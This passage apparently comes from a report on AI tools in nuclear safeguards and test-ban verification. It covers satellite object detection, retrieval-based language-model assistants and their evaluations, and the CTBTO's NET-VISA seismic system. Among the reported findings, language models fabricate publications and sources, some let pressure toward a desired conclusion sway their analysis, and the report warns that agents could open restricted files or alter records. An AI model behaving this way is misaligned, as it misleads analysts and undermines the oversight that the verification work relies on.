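Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *EXPERT* lists more ambitious questions that the project is meant to answer, such as which topics a country will publish on next, what it should do to acquire a certain capability, and whether it could have acquired one if events had gone differently. In the 2022 paper, all of this is future work. Glenski and colleagues demonstrated a way to organise more papers than analysts could read, but they did not test whether the parts they had built would have revealed a real weapons programme. An analyst can use the map to see who is capable of working on enrichment, but needs other evidence to say whether they are doing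 it in secret.

### Finding a site in a satellite image

Equipment and scientists eventually need a building. A large building is hard to hide from satellites, but it takes up very little of what they photograph. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), contrasts the agency's work with face recognition at an airport. A traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the picture, while the objects NGA looks for fill very roughly 0.00002 percent. In an image of 100 million pixels, that would be 20 pixels.

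Object detection software examines a large image in small, overlapping windows. A neural network scores each window on how closely it resembles the object, and the software flags those with high scores. Because there are so many windows, even a small error rate is a problem. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* that a detector with 99 percent accuracy can still make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, an area smaller than Lebanon. They warn that so many errors lead to "error fatigue" among the people who review the flags.

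Cannaday and colleagues tested a way to reduce these errors in a search for air-defence missile sites. They trained a network on 101 sites elsewhere in China and ran it over about 90,000 square kilometres of the south-east, where they knew of 16 sites. In an earlier study of the same area, Marcum and colleagues had found all 16 but left people about 2,100 candidate locations to check. Checking them took around 42 minutes, whereas a conventional visual search would have taken about 57 hours. The newer network also found all 16 and reduced the candidates to 354.

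The team then looked for the parts of a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. A candidate with several of these parts nearby is more likely to be real than one that only has the right overall shape. Combining the detections cut errors by more than 85 percent without losing any of the 16 sites. If that reduction applies to the 338 false candidates left by the newer network, about 50 would remain. Roughly one candidate in four would then be a real site, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the earlier study.

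This is one of the better tests in the field because it covers a large area with a realistic base rate and measures misses as well as workload. But it included only 16 known sites, and finding all of them is compatible with a miss rate of up to 17 percent, by the same calculation as for the surveillance tool. Two of the 16 were discovered in the earlier machine-assisted study, so the list of known sites was incomplete before then. Any site that both people and software overlooked would not count as a miss.

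### Too few examples

Missile sites are easier to find in satellite images than most undeclared nuclear facilities. China built many of its sites to similar plans, and they stand in the open. An enrichment plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial hall or under a mountain, and there are few examples to train a network on.

Examples are scarce even for nuclear power plants, which are large and publicly known. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a worldwide collection that yielded only 202 usable images of 185 plants. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024) describes how researchers generated more by further training Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, on images of nuclear facilities. They could also give it a layout to follow. Generated images can vary the lighting,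 surroundings and arrangement, but they cannot train a detector to recognize a secret plant if nobody has seen one.

Another response is to use methods that need fewer examples. Bou, Facciolo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Robust Features for Few-Shot Object Detection in Satellite Imagery*, use a pretrained network to turn images into lists of numbers, as the Model Trainer does. They combine the lists for each type of object into a "prototype", then label each new part of an image with the type whose prototype it most resembles. The method outperformed several others on two public datasets, but those contain common objects such as aircraft, and it could perform quite differently on nuclear sites.

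The missile study suggests a third approach, which is to look for components. Its 101 training sites provided many more examples of components, with 3,910 of empty launch pads and 1,976 of missiles. For a nuclear facility, the components might be cooling equipment, ventilation stacks, security fences or electrical substations. Each is also common elsewhere, so identifying a nuclear facility would depend mostly on finding them in combination.

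Change detection software aligns two images of the same place from different dates and flags the differences. It does not need examples to learn from because it does not identify what has changed. It can therefore pick up a new tunnel entrance or a cleared hillside that no object detector has been trained to recognise, but it can also flag shadows, crops, snow and every new warehouse. Inspectors face the same trade-off with motion detection in surveillance video.

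Analysts can limit the false alarms by watching a few places closely, such as the area around a known research centre, but watching the whole world is harder. In July 2026, NGA was asking companies for AI that could detect changes worldwide to keep its basic maps and geographic data up to date (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*).

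### Images that no analyst has interpreted

NGA analyses satellite and aerial images for the US military, policymakers and other intelligence agencies. Its deputy director, Markham (2026), told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* that automated tools, including those for change detection and pattern recognition, do about 30 percent of the agency's basic analytic work. Markham also said that military commands using NGA Maven, the agency's object detection program, report that it has cut the time needed to detect objects of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases. NGA's director, Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, expects the volume of data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

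These figures measure labour and speed in the agency's work generally, not at nuclear sites specifically. They do not include rates of misses or false alarms. The agency has a programme for checking models against its standards. Whitworth (2025) announced the first two accreditations in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, but did not publish error rates for either model.

Some NGA products now reach readers without any human editing. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, NGA puts a template around them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. Whitworth said readers can tell from the template that the product "has not been touched by human hands". The template includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. Software fills in the label from information about the product.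 NGA declined to release the template or its full wording.

The label is useful because a commander or president who sees it can ask for an analyst's opinion. But it describes how the agency made the product, not how likely the product is to be wrong. In most hybrid decision systems, an analyst reviews the software's flags before anyone acts on them. With this label, the reader has to decide whether a review is necessary, often without the training to interpret the image.

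Whitworth accepted that a person may need to double-check the machine in targeting, warning and navigation safety. The agency's position in May 2026 was similar but less specific. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), Bredenkamp says that AI "does not replace human judgment" and that people remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". At the time, the agency was still finalising its framework for using AI. An image of a possible enrichment plant would presumably count as important, but whether a person reviews it may depend on software first recognising what it might show.

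### Would these methods find an unfamiliar programme?

Most of these methods start from something analysts already know, such as a list of companies, a set of search terms or images of existing sites, so they may find only programmes that resemble those already exposed. A state that uses new suppliers, makes its own equipment and keeps its scientists from publishing would leave different evidence. Arterburn and colleagues warn that companies on government lists are not a representative sample of those involved in proliferation. Their random forest was good at recognising listed companies but poor at finding others.

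The autoencoder, however, highlighted a company that the manual search had missed because the company had no recorded trade with others previously linked to weapons programmes. The company was about 30 minutes from a research laboratory and an enrichment facility that had known links to a weapons programme. Analysts could find no online presence or corporate registration for it, but it had imported lathes, heat exchangers, valves and measuring instruments. The US government later took action against two of its foreign suppliers. This is some evidence that a model can find companies outside the known network, although this company's location and purchases were of a familiar kind.

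Supporters of these systems can also reply that the output is only a lead for people to check. This is a good answer to worries about false accusations. If an analyst investigates 50 companies and clears 40, the mistaken leads mainly waste the analyst's time, provided that nobody treats the ranking as a finding of guilt. But analysts cannot check a lead that the software never produced, so the objection about unfamiliar programmes remains.

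There is fairly strong evidence that software saves time and can bring relevant companies and sites to an analyst's attention. There is much less evidence about how often it misses them, and the best of it comes from missile sites. Nuclear programmes are too rare for a similar test. Even if researchers had complete data on five past secret programmes and a model detected all five, the 95 percent upper limit on its miss rate would be 45 percent.

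Researchers could learn more by withholding some known cases from the model. They could train it on companies listed before a certain year and count how many of those listed later rank near the top. They could also leave out one country's entire network and see whether a model trained on the others detects it. That would test the objection more directly, though it would still exclude any programme that nobody has discovered.

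## Language models as assistants to safeguards analysts

Once software has found a set of papers, news reports or company records, an analyst still has to read them and work out what they reveal about a state. The IAEA's Open-Source Information System continuously collects material from the web, and analysts review and tag it, and add the useful items to a library. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* that analysts' searches depend on exact terms. A search for "uranium hexafluoride" can miss a paper that calls the compound "UF6". The IAEA has built prototypes that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle.

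A language model can answer an analyst's questions about such documents. It writes each answer by choosing words that are probable given the question and the text so far. Probable words can still form a false statement, which researchers call a hallucination. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an assistant at Idaho National Laboratory that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model fabricated only 1.5 percent of the time on a public leaderboard, but the assistant fabricated publications when asked for the top five on microreactors. The rate evidently depends on the question, and safeguards analysts often ask about obscure publications.

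### Fine-tuning and retrieval

The training data of general models includes little text about safeguards and none of an agency's own files. An agency can add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples from the field and changes its weights. It can also use retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model unchanged. The system searches a document library for passages related to the question and gives them to the model, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.

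To find the passages, software cuts each document into short pieces. It then turns each piece and the question into lists of numbers, much as the Model Trainer does with images. If q is the question's list and d a passage's list, a common measure of how well they match is the cosine similarity:

S = (q·d) / (|q| × |d|).

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The system passes the few highest-scoring passages to the model. A high-scoring passage is on the right subject, but it may still be wrong or deny what the analyst is asking about. Lybeck and colleagues give the example of "The story is about a dog" and "The story is not about a dog", which look almost identical to software that only compares words.

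Parada and colleagues favour retrieval because it takes much less computing than fine-tuning and lets the agency update or remove documents at any time. An analyst can add a report and ask about it the same day. The analyst can also see which passages the model received, whereas a fine-tuned model has no built-in way to show which training document an answer came from.

Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, compared the two methods on 14 past exams for US reactor operators. The exams cover general reactor knowledge, not safeguards, and the pass mark is 80 percent. They used Gemma 4 31B, a medium-sized open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They fine-tuned it on 3,577 practice questions with worked explanations, and for retrieval they had it draw on government handbooks. The table gives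 ranges because they split the handbooks into passages in two different ways.

| Version of the model | Questions correct | Exams passed, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9% | 0 |
| With retrieval | 62.3–64.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 77.6–79.8% | 5–8 |

Fine-tuning helped more than retrieval, but the test conditions favoured it. The practice questions came from the same bank that the regulator used to write the exams, although Hwang and colleagues removed every question whose wording matched an exam question. A safeguards agency has no bank of thousands of past questions with known answers. Its library would also contain the specific documents that analysts ask about, while the handbooks in the study covered only general principles.

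The test also revealed a risk of fine-tuning. On one 2015 exam, the best version of the model scored 11 points below its average for that type of reactor, while the original model scored less than 4 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues think the practice questions covered that exam's topics poorly, and they warn that a model gives no sign of such a gap. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's reading of diagrams. Without retrieval, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 47 to 78 percent on text-only questions but fell from 71 to 65 percent on questions with figures. Only 136 questions had figures, so the drop could be due to chance.

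### What a knowledge graph adds

Ordinary retrieval works best when one passage contains the answer. Suppose an analyst asks whether anyone at a certain institute has worked with a company that imported a vacuum furnace. One document may list the institute's staff, another may name a scientist as the company's adviser, and a shipping record may mention the furnace. The shipping record does not resemble the question much, because it names neither the institute nor the scientist.

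A knowledge graph stores facts like these as links between named things, as PNNL's EXPERT does for scientific papers. Software can follow the links from the institute to the scientist, the company and the furnace, and then give the model the source document for each link. Parada and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which short notes in the library link to one another and the software follows those links to find more context.

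Before today's language models, *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Reasoner* (Hohimer, Gastelum and colleagues, 2013) described a PNNL system that applied formal reasoning to a non-proliferation problem. More recently, *From Data to Evidence* (Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara) proposed combining a graph with retrieval for reactor licensing documents, with the chain of evidence rather than the language model as the authority.

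A graph's reliability depends on the accuracy of its links. If each link is correct 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of three is correct 0.95³, or about 86 percent, of the time. One wrong link can also make every answer that depends on it wrong.

### From a question to a checked answer

*RADIANT-LLM* (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for nuclear safety, security and safeguards documents that shows how these parts work together. An analyst might use a similar system to ask which papers from a certain institute deal with uranium enrichment.

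Before the analyst asks a question, software extracts the text of each document, and a model that can interpret images writes descriptions of the figures. The software accepts only approved, current documents, and it stores the text and descriptions with the title, authors, date and page number. When the question arrives, a language model called the "supervisor" chooses whether to search documents, images or spreadsheets, or to run a calculation. For this question, it would search the papers and use the stored details to narrow the results to the institute.

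The language model then drafts an answer that cites documents and pages. If a question depends on a figure and the search finds none, the system is supposed to refuse to answer. If the evidence conflicts, it shows the analyst the passages and a draft explanation instead of proceeding on its own.

Next, the analyst opens each citation. Software can confirm that a cited paper is in the library, which removes the crudest fabrications. The analyst still has to check that the cited page supports the claim, because a model can cite a real paper for something the paper does not contain.

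Omissions are harder to find, but the analyst can estimate how many there are by running a second search with a different method. Suppose the model lists eight relevant papers, a keyword search finds six, and four are on both lists. If the two searches miss papers independently, the library contains about 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 relevant papers. Together the searches found ten, so about two are still missing. But both searches will tend to miss papers with unusual wording, so the true total is probably higher.

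Asking the same question several times is another easy check, and Lybeck and colleagues recommend it for users who are not experts in machine learning. Widely varying answers are a warning sign, but consistent answers can share an error. Lybeck and colleagues asked three times for the stiffness of an alloy and got 207, 208 and 211 gigapascals. All three values are reasonable at room temperature, but the stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at about 1,090 °C, and none of the answers included a temperature.

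### Tests on nuclear documents

PNNL's AJAX was an early question-answering tool for this field. It used BERT, a Google language model that had learned general knowledge from Wikipedia but lacked knowledge of the nuclear field (PNNL, 2022). Wilson, Duskin and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Judgement Assistance from teXt (AJAX)*, found that fine-tuning on nuclear texts made such models better at short factual questions. They also added a way to trace an answer back to its source text, because analysts need to check every claim against the original document. Retrieval now does this more directly by finding the source before the model answers.

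Analysts also need to know where reported activities take place. *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, a 2025 study from Argonne National Laboratory, evaluated how well models identify locations from open-source text. Because place names can be ambiguous, descriptions can be vague, and some reports are false, the team checked the models' output against authoritative geographic data and had people review it. The team concluded that the models could speed up the work considerably but that their answers needed systematic verification. Argonne's summary gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much the checks improved the results.

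The two kinds of check catch different errors. Geographic data can show that a town does not exist or lies in the wrong country. If two towns in the same province share a name, both pass that check, and a person has to decide from context which one the report means. Neither check helps if the report is false.

Ndum and colleagues describe their tests of RADIANT-LLM in much more detail. They wrote 12 questions about a design report for a used nuclear fuel storage facility and put the report in a library of 250 documents totaling more than 16,000 pages. Experts scored each answer's correctness from 0 to 1 and recorded the share of its claims that had no support and whether it cited a page they had chosen in advance. RADIANT-LLM used GPT-5, while the systems it was compared with used the newer GPT-5.2.

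| System | Correctness | Unsupported claims | Answers citing an expected page |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT-LLM | 0.88 | 8% | 83% |
| ChatGPT with web search | 0.78 | 6% | 0% |
| University chat service, no web search | 0.47 | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 0.47 | 49% | 0% |

Access to documents made a large difference. The comparison between RADIANT-LLM and ChatGPT is less clear, because ChatGPT made slightly fewer unsupported claims. RADIANT-LLM's main advantage was that it cited the right page for 10 of the 12 questions, which let an analyst trace its answers. Because there were so few questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 55 to 95 percent. The test also favoured RADIANT-LLM, since its library contained the report and the other systems had to find it or answer without it.

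Ndum and colleagues also varied the size of the library from one document to 250, this time using GPT-5.2 throughout. In nine of ten runs, correctness was between 0.85 and 0.98. In the other run, with 100 documents, it fell to 0.60, and 47 percent of claims had no support. A repeat with the same settings scored 0.94 with no unsupported claims. Ndum and colleagues attribute the bad run to randomness in how models generate text, not to a systematic failure. Even so, an analyst who asks a question once cannot tell whether the answer comes from a good run or a bad one.

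In a smaller test with 15 questions about three textbook pages, the quality of the library mattered as much as which model answered. The share of GPT-4o's claims that had no support fell from 48 percent when it had read the figures itself to 10 percent when it used a library that GPT-5.2 had prepared. An agency could therefore use a strong model once to prepare public documents and a weaker one to answer everyday questions.

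All 12 questions about the design report had an answer in a known document. An analyst looking for undeclared activity more often needs to find every relevant document or establish that there are none. The test did not measure how often RADIANT-LLM misses relevant documents in such a search.

### Tests in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies face similar problems and have tested models on tasks that require more judgement. In a 2025 thesis, Andrew Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political aims of past wars and compared the results with a human research team's. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* reports that ChatGPT agreed with the team in 60 percent of cases and DeepSeek in 53 percent. The models had particular trouble recognising how important territorial defence was. Some of the disagreement may not be model error, because war aims are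 open to interpretation and two human teams would not always agree either.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026), Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at the research institute RAND had models check claims against policy reports and sort them into six categories of truthfulness. The categories distinguished, for example, unsupported claims from partly inaccurate ones. The models' accuracy was between 48 and 54 percent, much better than the 17 percent or so expected from random guessing. They are still a poor substitute for an analyst opening the source. Abdurahaman and colleagues tested baseline systems and recommend trying newer reasoning models, which may well do better.

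US intelligence agencies also have formal standards for analysis, including objectivity, independence from political considerations and traceability to sources. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires each agency to evaluate its products against these standards. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit asks how to verify that a model meets them. The unit notes that models can give different answers to identical questions and invent sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did that.

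John Borek and Seth Marcotte used the standards to rate Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against human analysts, as described in the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026). The models did best at arguing clearly, staying relevant and analysing alternatives. They struggled to describe how credible their sources were, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgements. This combination is a problem for safeguards, where much of the evidence is weak, because a well-argued summary can make a single doubtful news report look like an established fact.

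A more capable model is not necessarily more objective. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tests 14 leading models on data analysis, both under neutral conditions and under pressure towards a particular conclusion. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure. An analyst who asks for evidence that a site is secretly enriching uranium applies this kind of pressure, perhaps without meaning to. As a precaution, the analyst can also ask for evidence that it is not, and check whether the model's overall assessment changes.

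Models can also struggle with how events unfold over time, which matters when an analyst wants to know whether purchases came before or after construction. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* tests how well 13 models describe data that change over time and finds that many have difficulty. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI output. The CIA (2026) has published a warning that analysts under time pressure may accept AI-generated text uncritically, and that AI may steer them towards mainstream interpretations.

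### The IAEA workshop's advice in late 2026

The outside experts at the IAEA's January 2025 workshop called fabricated answers "currently an inevitable feature" of generative AI, preferred retrieval to fine-tuning, and recommended small, specialised models for many tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, and not all of this advice applies equally well today.

Fabricated answers have become less common. In Ndum and colleagues' test on textbook pages, the share of unsupported claims fell from 48 percent with GPT-4o to less than 1 percent with GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 also produced the bad run with 100 documents, so the advice to check answers still holds, as does the workshop's warning that a system may give a wrong answer when it should report that it has none.

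The workshop's statement that AI "does not reason" is out of date. Current models work through problems in many steps, and agents can run a search, read the results and decide what to look for next. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026) applies this approach to questions that require evidence from several documents, though it too recommends expert oversight. These abilities make the workshop's security warnings about agents more important. Like a model that only answers questions, an agent can mislead an analyst, but if it has access to an agency's systems, it can also open restricted files or alter records. The experts also wanted people to keep control of findings and conclusions, and who should be responsible for those is a separate question from how capable the models are.

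The advice on small models is still sound for narrow tasks. A simple classifier can sort papers by stage of the fuel cycle, costs little to run, and is easier to test because it has only a few possible outputs. Open-ended questions are harder. The original Gemma model failed all 14 reactor exams, and even the best adapted version failed six. Hwang and colleagues did both the fine-tuning and the testing on a single workstation, which weakens the workshop's objection that fine-tuning takes a lot of resources, but not its objection that a fine-tuned model needs regular updates.

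### Which models an agency can run

An agency cannot simply choose the best model, because much of its information is confidential. States give the IAEA details of their facilities and nuclear material that they do not want others to see. Most of the strongest models are closed, so the agency has to send its questions to servers the developer controls. Hwang and colleagues note that data rules at utilities and national laboratories often forbid this, however accurate the model is. Regulators also want to inspect a model's weights, training data and document index, which they cannot do with a closed model.

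Ndum and colleagues propose a compromise in which the documents stay on the agency's computers and the outside model receives only the question and the passages needed to answer it. This reduces the data that leaves the agency, but those passages may be the most sensitive ones. Even a question about public documents can reveal which site the agency suspects.

Another option is to run a closed model in a restricted government cloud, as Idaho National Laboratory did with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure Government. This can work for a US laboratory but would be harder for the IAEA, since member states could object to storing information about their facilities in one government's cloud.

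The most secure option is an open-weight model on the agency's own computers, with no network connection. Ndum and colleagues' system can also run this way. An agency that chooses this option has to maintain the model itself, usually gets weaker performance, and has fewer ways to improve the model. Hwang and colleagues could use a closed Google model to write the explanations for their practice questions because the exam material was public, but an agency could not do this with confidential files.

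Even if the IAEA keeps everything in-house, it still has to control access within the agency. Not every analyst will be allowed to see every file, even on the single data platform it is planning. A model can repeat any passage it receives, so the search has to check an analyst's permissions before it retrieves anything.

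## Detecting nuclear tests and smuggled material with automatic alarms and human analysts

Language models are so new to safeguards that few tests have measured how often they fail. Two older hybrid decision systems have a much longer record. The CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna searches ground tremors, underwater sound and other signals for evidence of nuclear explosions. At ports and land borders, customs officers use radiation monitors to search for smuggled nuclear material. In both systems, most alarms have harmless causes, and a person makes the final decision about each one.

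### From ground tremors to a reviewed bulletin

CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified monitoring stations at the end of 2025, out of a planned 321. Most of them record waves, and software first scans each recording for possible signals. It compares the signal's average strength over a short, recent period with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. It also estimates the wave's direction and angle of arrival, which gives a rough distance to the source.

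Many detections are just local noise. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reports many thousands of detections a day, of which up to 90 percent are false.

The software then groups detections from different stations that could have come from one event, such as an earthquake or an explosion. Seismologists know roughly how long a wave takes to travel a given distance through the Earth, so an event at a certain place and time should produce detections at predictable moments. Forming an event usually requires matching detections at three stations, according to Russell (2017), in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*.

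The data centre issues three automatic bulletins, about one, four and six hours after the signals arrive. The first relies on the main seismic and underwater stations. The centre uses the events in that bulletin to decide which auxiliary seismic stations to request data from, so the later bulletins are more complete.

Analysts review every event in the last of the three automatic bulletins. They correct arrival times, add detections that the software missed and delete events that it built from unrelated noise. When the software has split one large earthquake into several events or mixed two earthquakes together, they reassign the detections to the correct events. They also add missed events, which they find with a scanning tool or by noticing a strong signal that belongs to no event. In 2013, the automatic bulletin contained 54,327 events, and the analysts' list contained 42,782, or about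 117 a day.

Events with enough good detections go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which the centre sends to member states. The centre could include weaker events, but earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. How small an event the bulletin covers therefore depends partly on how much work analysts can do.

For many years, a program called Global Association did the grouping. Arora and colleagues report that it missed nearly a third of the seismic events in the relevant magnitude range and that about half the events it reported were spurious.

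### How NET-VISA uses silent stations

Global Association tries out combinations of detections at points all over the globe and settles conflicts between them with rules that are hard to tune. It ignores stations that detected nothing. NET-VISA, which Arora and colleagues began developing in 2009, searches for the set of events that best explains the whole pattern of detections and silences. It uses Bayes' rule:

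P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events).

The first term on the right is the "prior", which describes how often events of each size occur in each place. The second is the probability that the stations would produce these detections if those events had happened. It accounts for travel times, each station's sensitivity and its rate of false detections.

To decide whether a single event belongs in the set, NET-VISA calculates a score that compares two explanations. In one, the event happened. In the other, it did not, and its supposed detections are noise or echoes of earlier waves. A simplified version of the score is

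S = E × (p₁L₁ × p₂L₂ × …) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

E is the prior for such an event. For each station with a matching detection, p is the chance that it would have registered the event, and L is how much better the event explains the detection than noise does. For each silent station, q is the chance that it would have registered the event. NET-VISA deletes events with scores below 1.

Suppose E = 0.001 and three stations have matching detections, each with p = 0.8 and L = 50. The score is 0.001 × (0.8 × 50)³ = 64, so the event looks real. But if two other stations were each 90 percent likely to register such an event and neither did, the score falls to 64 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. NET-VISA would then discard the event and treat the three detections as a coincidence.

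It cannot calculate the score of every possible set of events, so it improves a rough guess step by step. It traces each detection back to a place and time where an event could have caused it, and adds the most promising events. Then it reassigns detections to whichever event explains them best. It also tries 100 random changes to each event's position, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best version. After many rounds, it removes the events that still score too low.

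If a station records no signal, that is evidence that no event happened only if the station was working. CTBTO carried out maintenance or gave technical support at more than 130 stations in 2025.

### What the new program finds and misses

Arora and colleagues compared both programs' results with the analysts' list for seven days that were not in NET-VISA's training data. Global Association found 69.7 percent of the 832 events on the list and missed about 252. NET-VISA found 88.5 percent and missed about 96, without reporting more false events. Its advantage was greatest for events with limited evidence. When nearly all the stations that detected an event were on one side of it, NET-VISA found 77 percent of events and Global Association found 49 percent.

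The data centre began running NET-VISA continuously in June 2012. Arora reported that it could cut missed events by a factor of two to three with the same rate of false events. The table shows how the two programs performed in that first test and over 13 months of regular operation.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, seven test days | 30% | 12% |
| Events missed, July 2018 to July 2019 | 30% | 14% |
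| Automatic events absent from the reviewed bulletin, July 2018 to July 2019 | 56% | 53% |

NET-VISA still missed fewer events in daily use, but the share of unconfirmed events that analysts had to handle fell only slightly. Some of these were real events too weak for the reviewed bulletin, so fewer than 53 percent were false. The centre accepts many false alarms on purpose. When its staff chose how much past data NET-VISA should learn from, they weighted a missed event ten times as heavily as a false one.

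These miss rates treat the analysts' work as the correct answer, but analysts miss some events too. In one trial, two analysts re-examined three days of data that the centre had already reviewed, this time with 116 extra events from NET-VISA. They accepted 42 of the extra events, including six that were strong enough for the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Both the software and the people had missed these events in the first review, although the people had gone through the whole automatic bulletin.

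Since January 2018, all analysts have reviewed NET-VISA's additional events after finishing with the older program's bulletin. In 2025, the member states' working group on verification approved NET-VISA's bulletin as the starting point for the analysts' review. The approved version uses "long-term priors", which *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes as learned from roughly five to ten years of data and applied for a year or more. Each week, earlier versions updated much of what they had learned, using the latest 60 days of analysts' results.

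The longer period makes the results more consistent. It should also slow a possible feedback loop in which analysts accept a mistake by NET-VISA and the program then learns from their bulletin to treat it as correct.

### Would it overlook a test in a quiet region?

NET-VISA's prior places most events where earthquakes have occurred before. This could work against the network's purpose, because a state might conduct a secret test in a place with no earthquakes. To guard against that, Arora and colleagues spread 0.1 percent of the prior evenly over the Earth.

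Evidence from the stations usually affects an event's score far more than the location does. NET-VISA records scores as logarithms, so an event needs a total above zero. When staff ran it on data from 2013, that year's North Korean nuclear test scored 821.5 in total, even though its location lowered the score by 12.7.

Location matters more for a weak event than for a strong one like that. Arora and colleagues describe an event north of New Zealand that only three stations detected. Its total was 16.0, after a reduction of 9.9 for location. The older program had placed the same event in an area with few earthquakes, where the reduction would have been 17.2. If the other evidence had been equally good there, the total would still have been about 8.7. The prior would not have ruled the event out, but it can shift the estimated location of a poorly located event towards an area with many earthquakes,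 where an explosion would attract less suspicion.

### Explosions near the detection limit

According to *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), the network can detect explosions larger than about 100 tons of TNT anywhere in the world. It can detect smaller ones in some regions. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* reports that the network detected and located all six North Korean tests. The uncertainty in their location shrank from 800 to about 100 square kilometres. Much smaller explosions are harder to confirm.

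*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) examines a claim by Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary, that a secret nuclear test took place at China's Lop Nor site that day. CTBTO reported no seismic event consistent with a nuclear explosion. Kitov lists three possibilities: the event was too weak for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened. A state can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and Kitov notes that the network's threshold is too high to detect weapon-sized explosions hidden this way.

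Waveform cross-correlation is one way to lower the threshold. Two events at nearly the same place send waves along nearly the same path, so their recordings at a given station have similar shapes even if one event is much weaker. Software can slide a new recording along an old one and calculate their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely their shapes match, at each position. A high value can reveal a signal too faint to stand out from the noise. The CTBTO is preparing software that compares new events with historical ones this way. The method works best at a known test site and is much less useful where no earlier event has been recorded.

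SIGVISA, a research successor to NET-VISA, includes the recordings themselves in its probability model. NET-VISA uses only the signals that the first step marked as detections, while SIGVISA can combine faint signals from several stations before determining whether any of them is real. Russell shows that recordings of five events at the North Korean test site are strongly correlated, and SIGVISA can use this kind of correlation.

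Deep learning is at an earlier stage in this work. A panel at the CTBTO's September 2025 conference, *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2025), discussed how it could support the organisation's work. Picking out arrivals in raw recordings is an obvious use, because analysts have labelled a large set of examples through decades of correcting arrival times. To show that a neural network is worth adopting, the centre would need to compare the network's results with the reviewed bulletin over a long period, as it did for NET-VISA.

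Waves can show that something exploded, but only radioactive particles or gases can show that the explosion was nuclear. Radioactive xenon can leak from an underground test, but reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release it, so some is always present in the air. The CTBTO has three mobile systems in Japan that measure how this background level varies, so that analysts can tell when a reading is unusual.

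### Why tiles and patients set off border alarms

Customs officers have the same problem with harmless radiation. About 1,300 radiation portal monitors screen cargo, vehicles and mail entering the United States, according to Marine Link. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has also installed monitors at seaports, airports and land crossings around the world. These operate alongside cameras that read printed text and scanners that show what is inside a container (Kuhn, Peña and colleagues, 2023, *Operationally Focused Data Analytics for Optimizing Radiation Portal Monitor–Based Nuclear Smuggling Detection*).

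A portal monitor counts gamma rays and neutrons as a vehicle drives through and raises an alarm if the count is well above the natural background. Tiles and granite can set it off because they contain traces of uranium and thorium. So can fertiliser, cat litter and people recently treated with radioactive medicine.

Suppose an ordinary truck produces an average of 1,000 counts. Because radioactive decay is random, the count will vary by about √1,000, or 32, from one identical truck to the next. An alarm threshold of 1,160, five times that variation above the average, will almost never be crossed by chance. But the size of the count is a poor measure of danger, because a load of granite that adds 400 counts will trigger the alarm every time, while a shielded piece of uranium that adds 100 usually will not.

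The energy of the gamma rays can help identify the material, because each radioactive isotope emits its own characteristic energies. However, many portal monitors use cheap plastic detectors that measure energy poorly, so they can detect radiation from a truck but can't identify its source.

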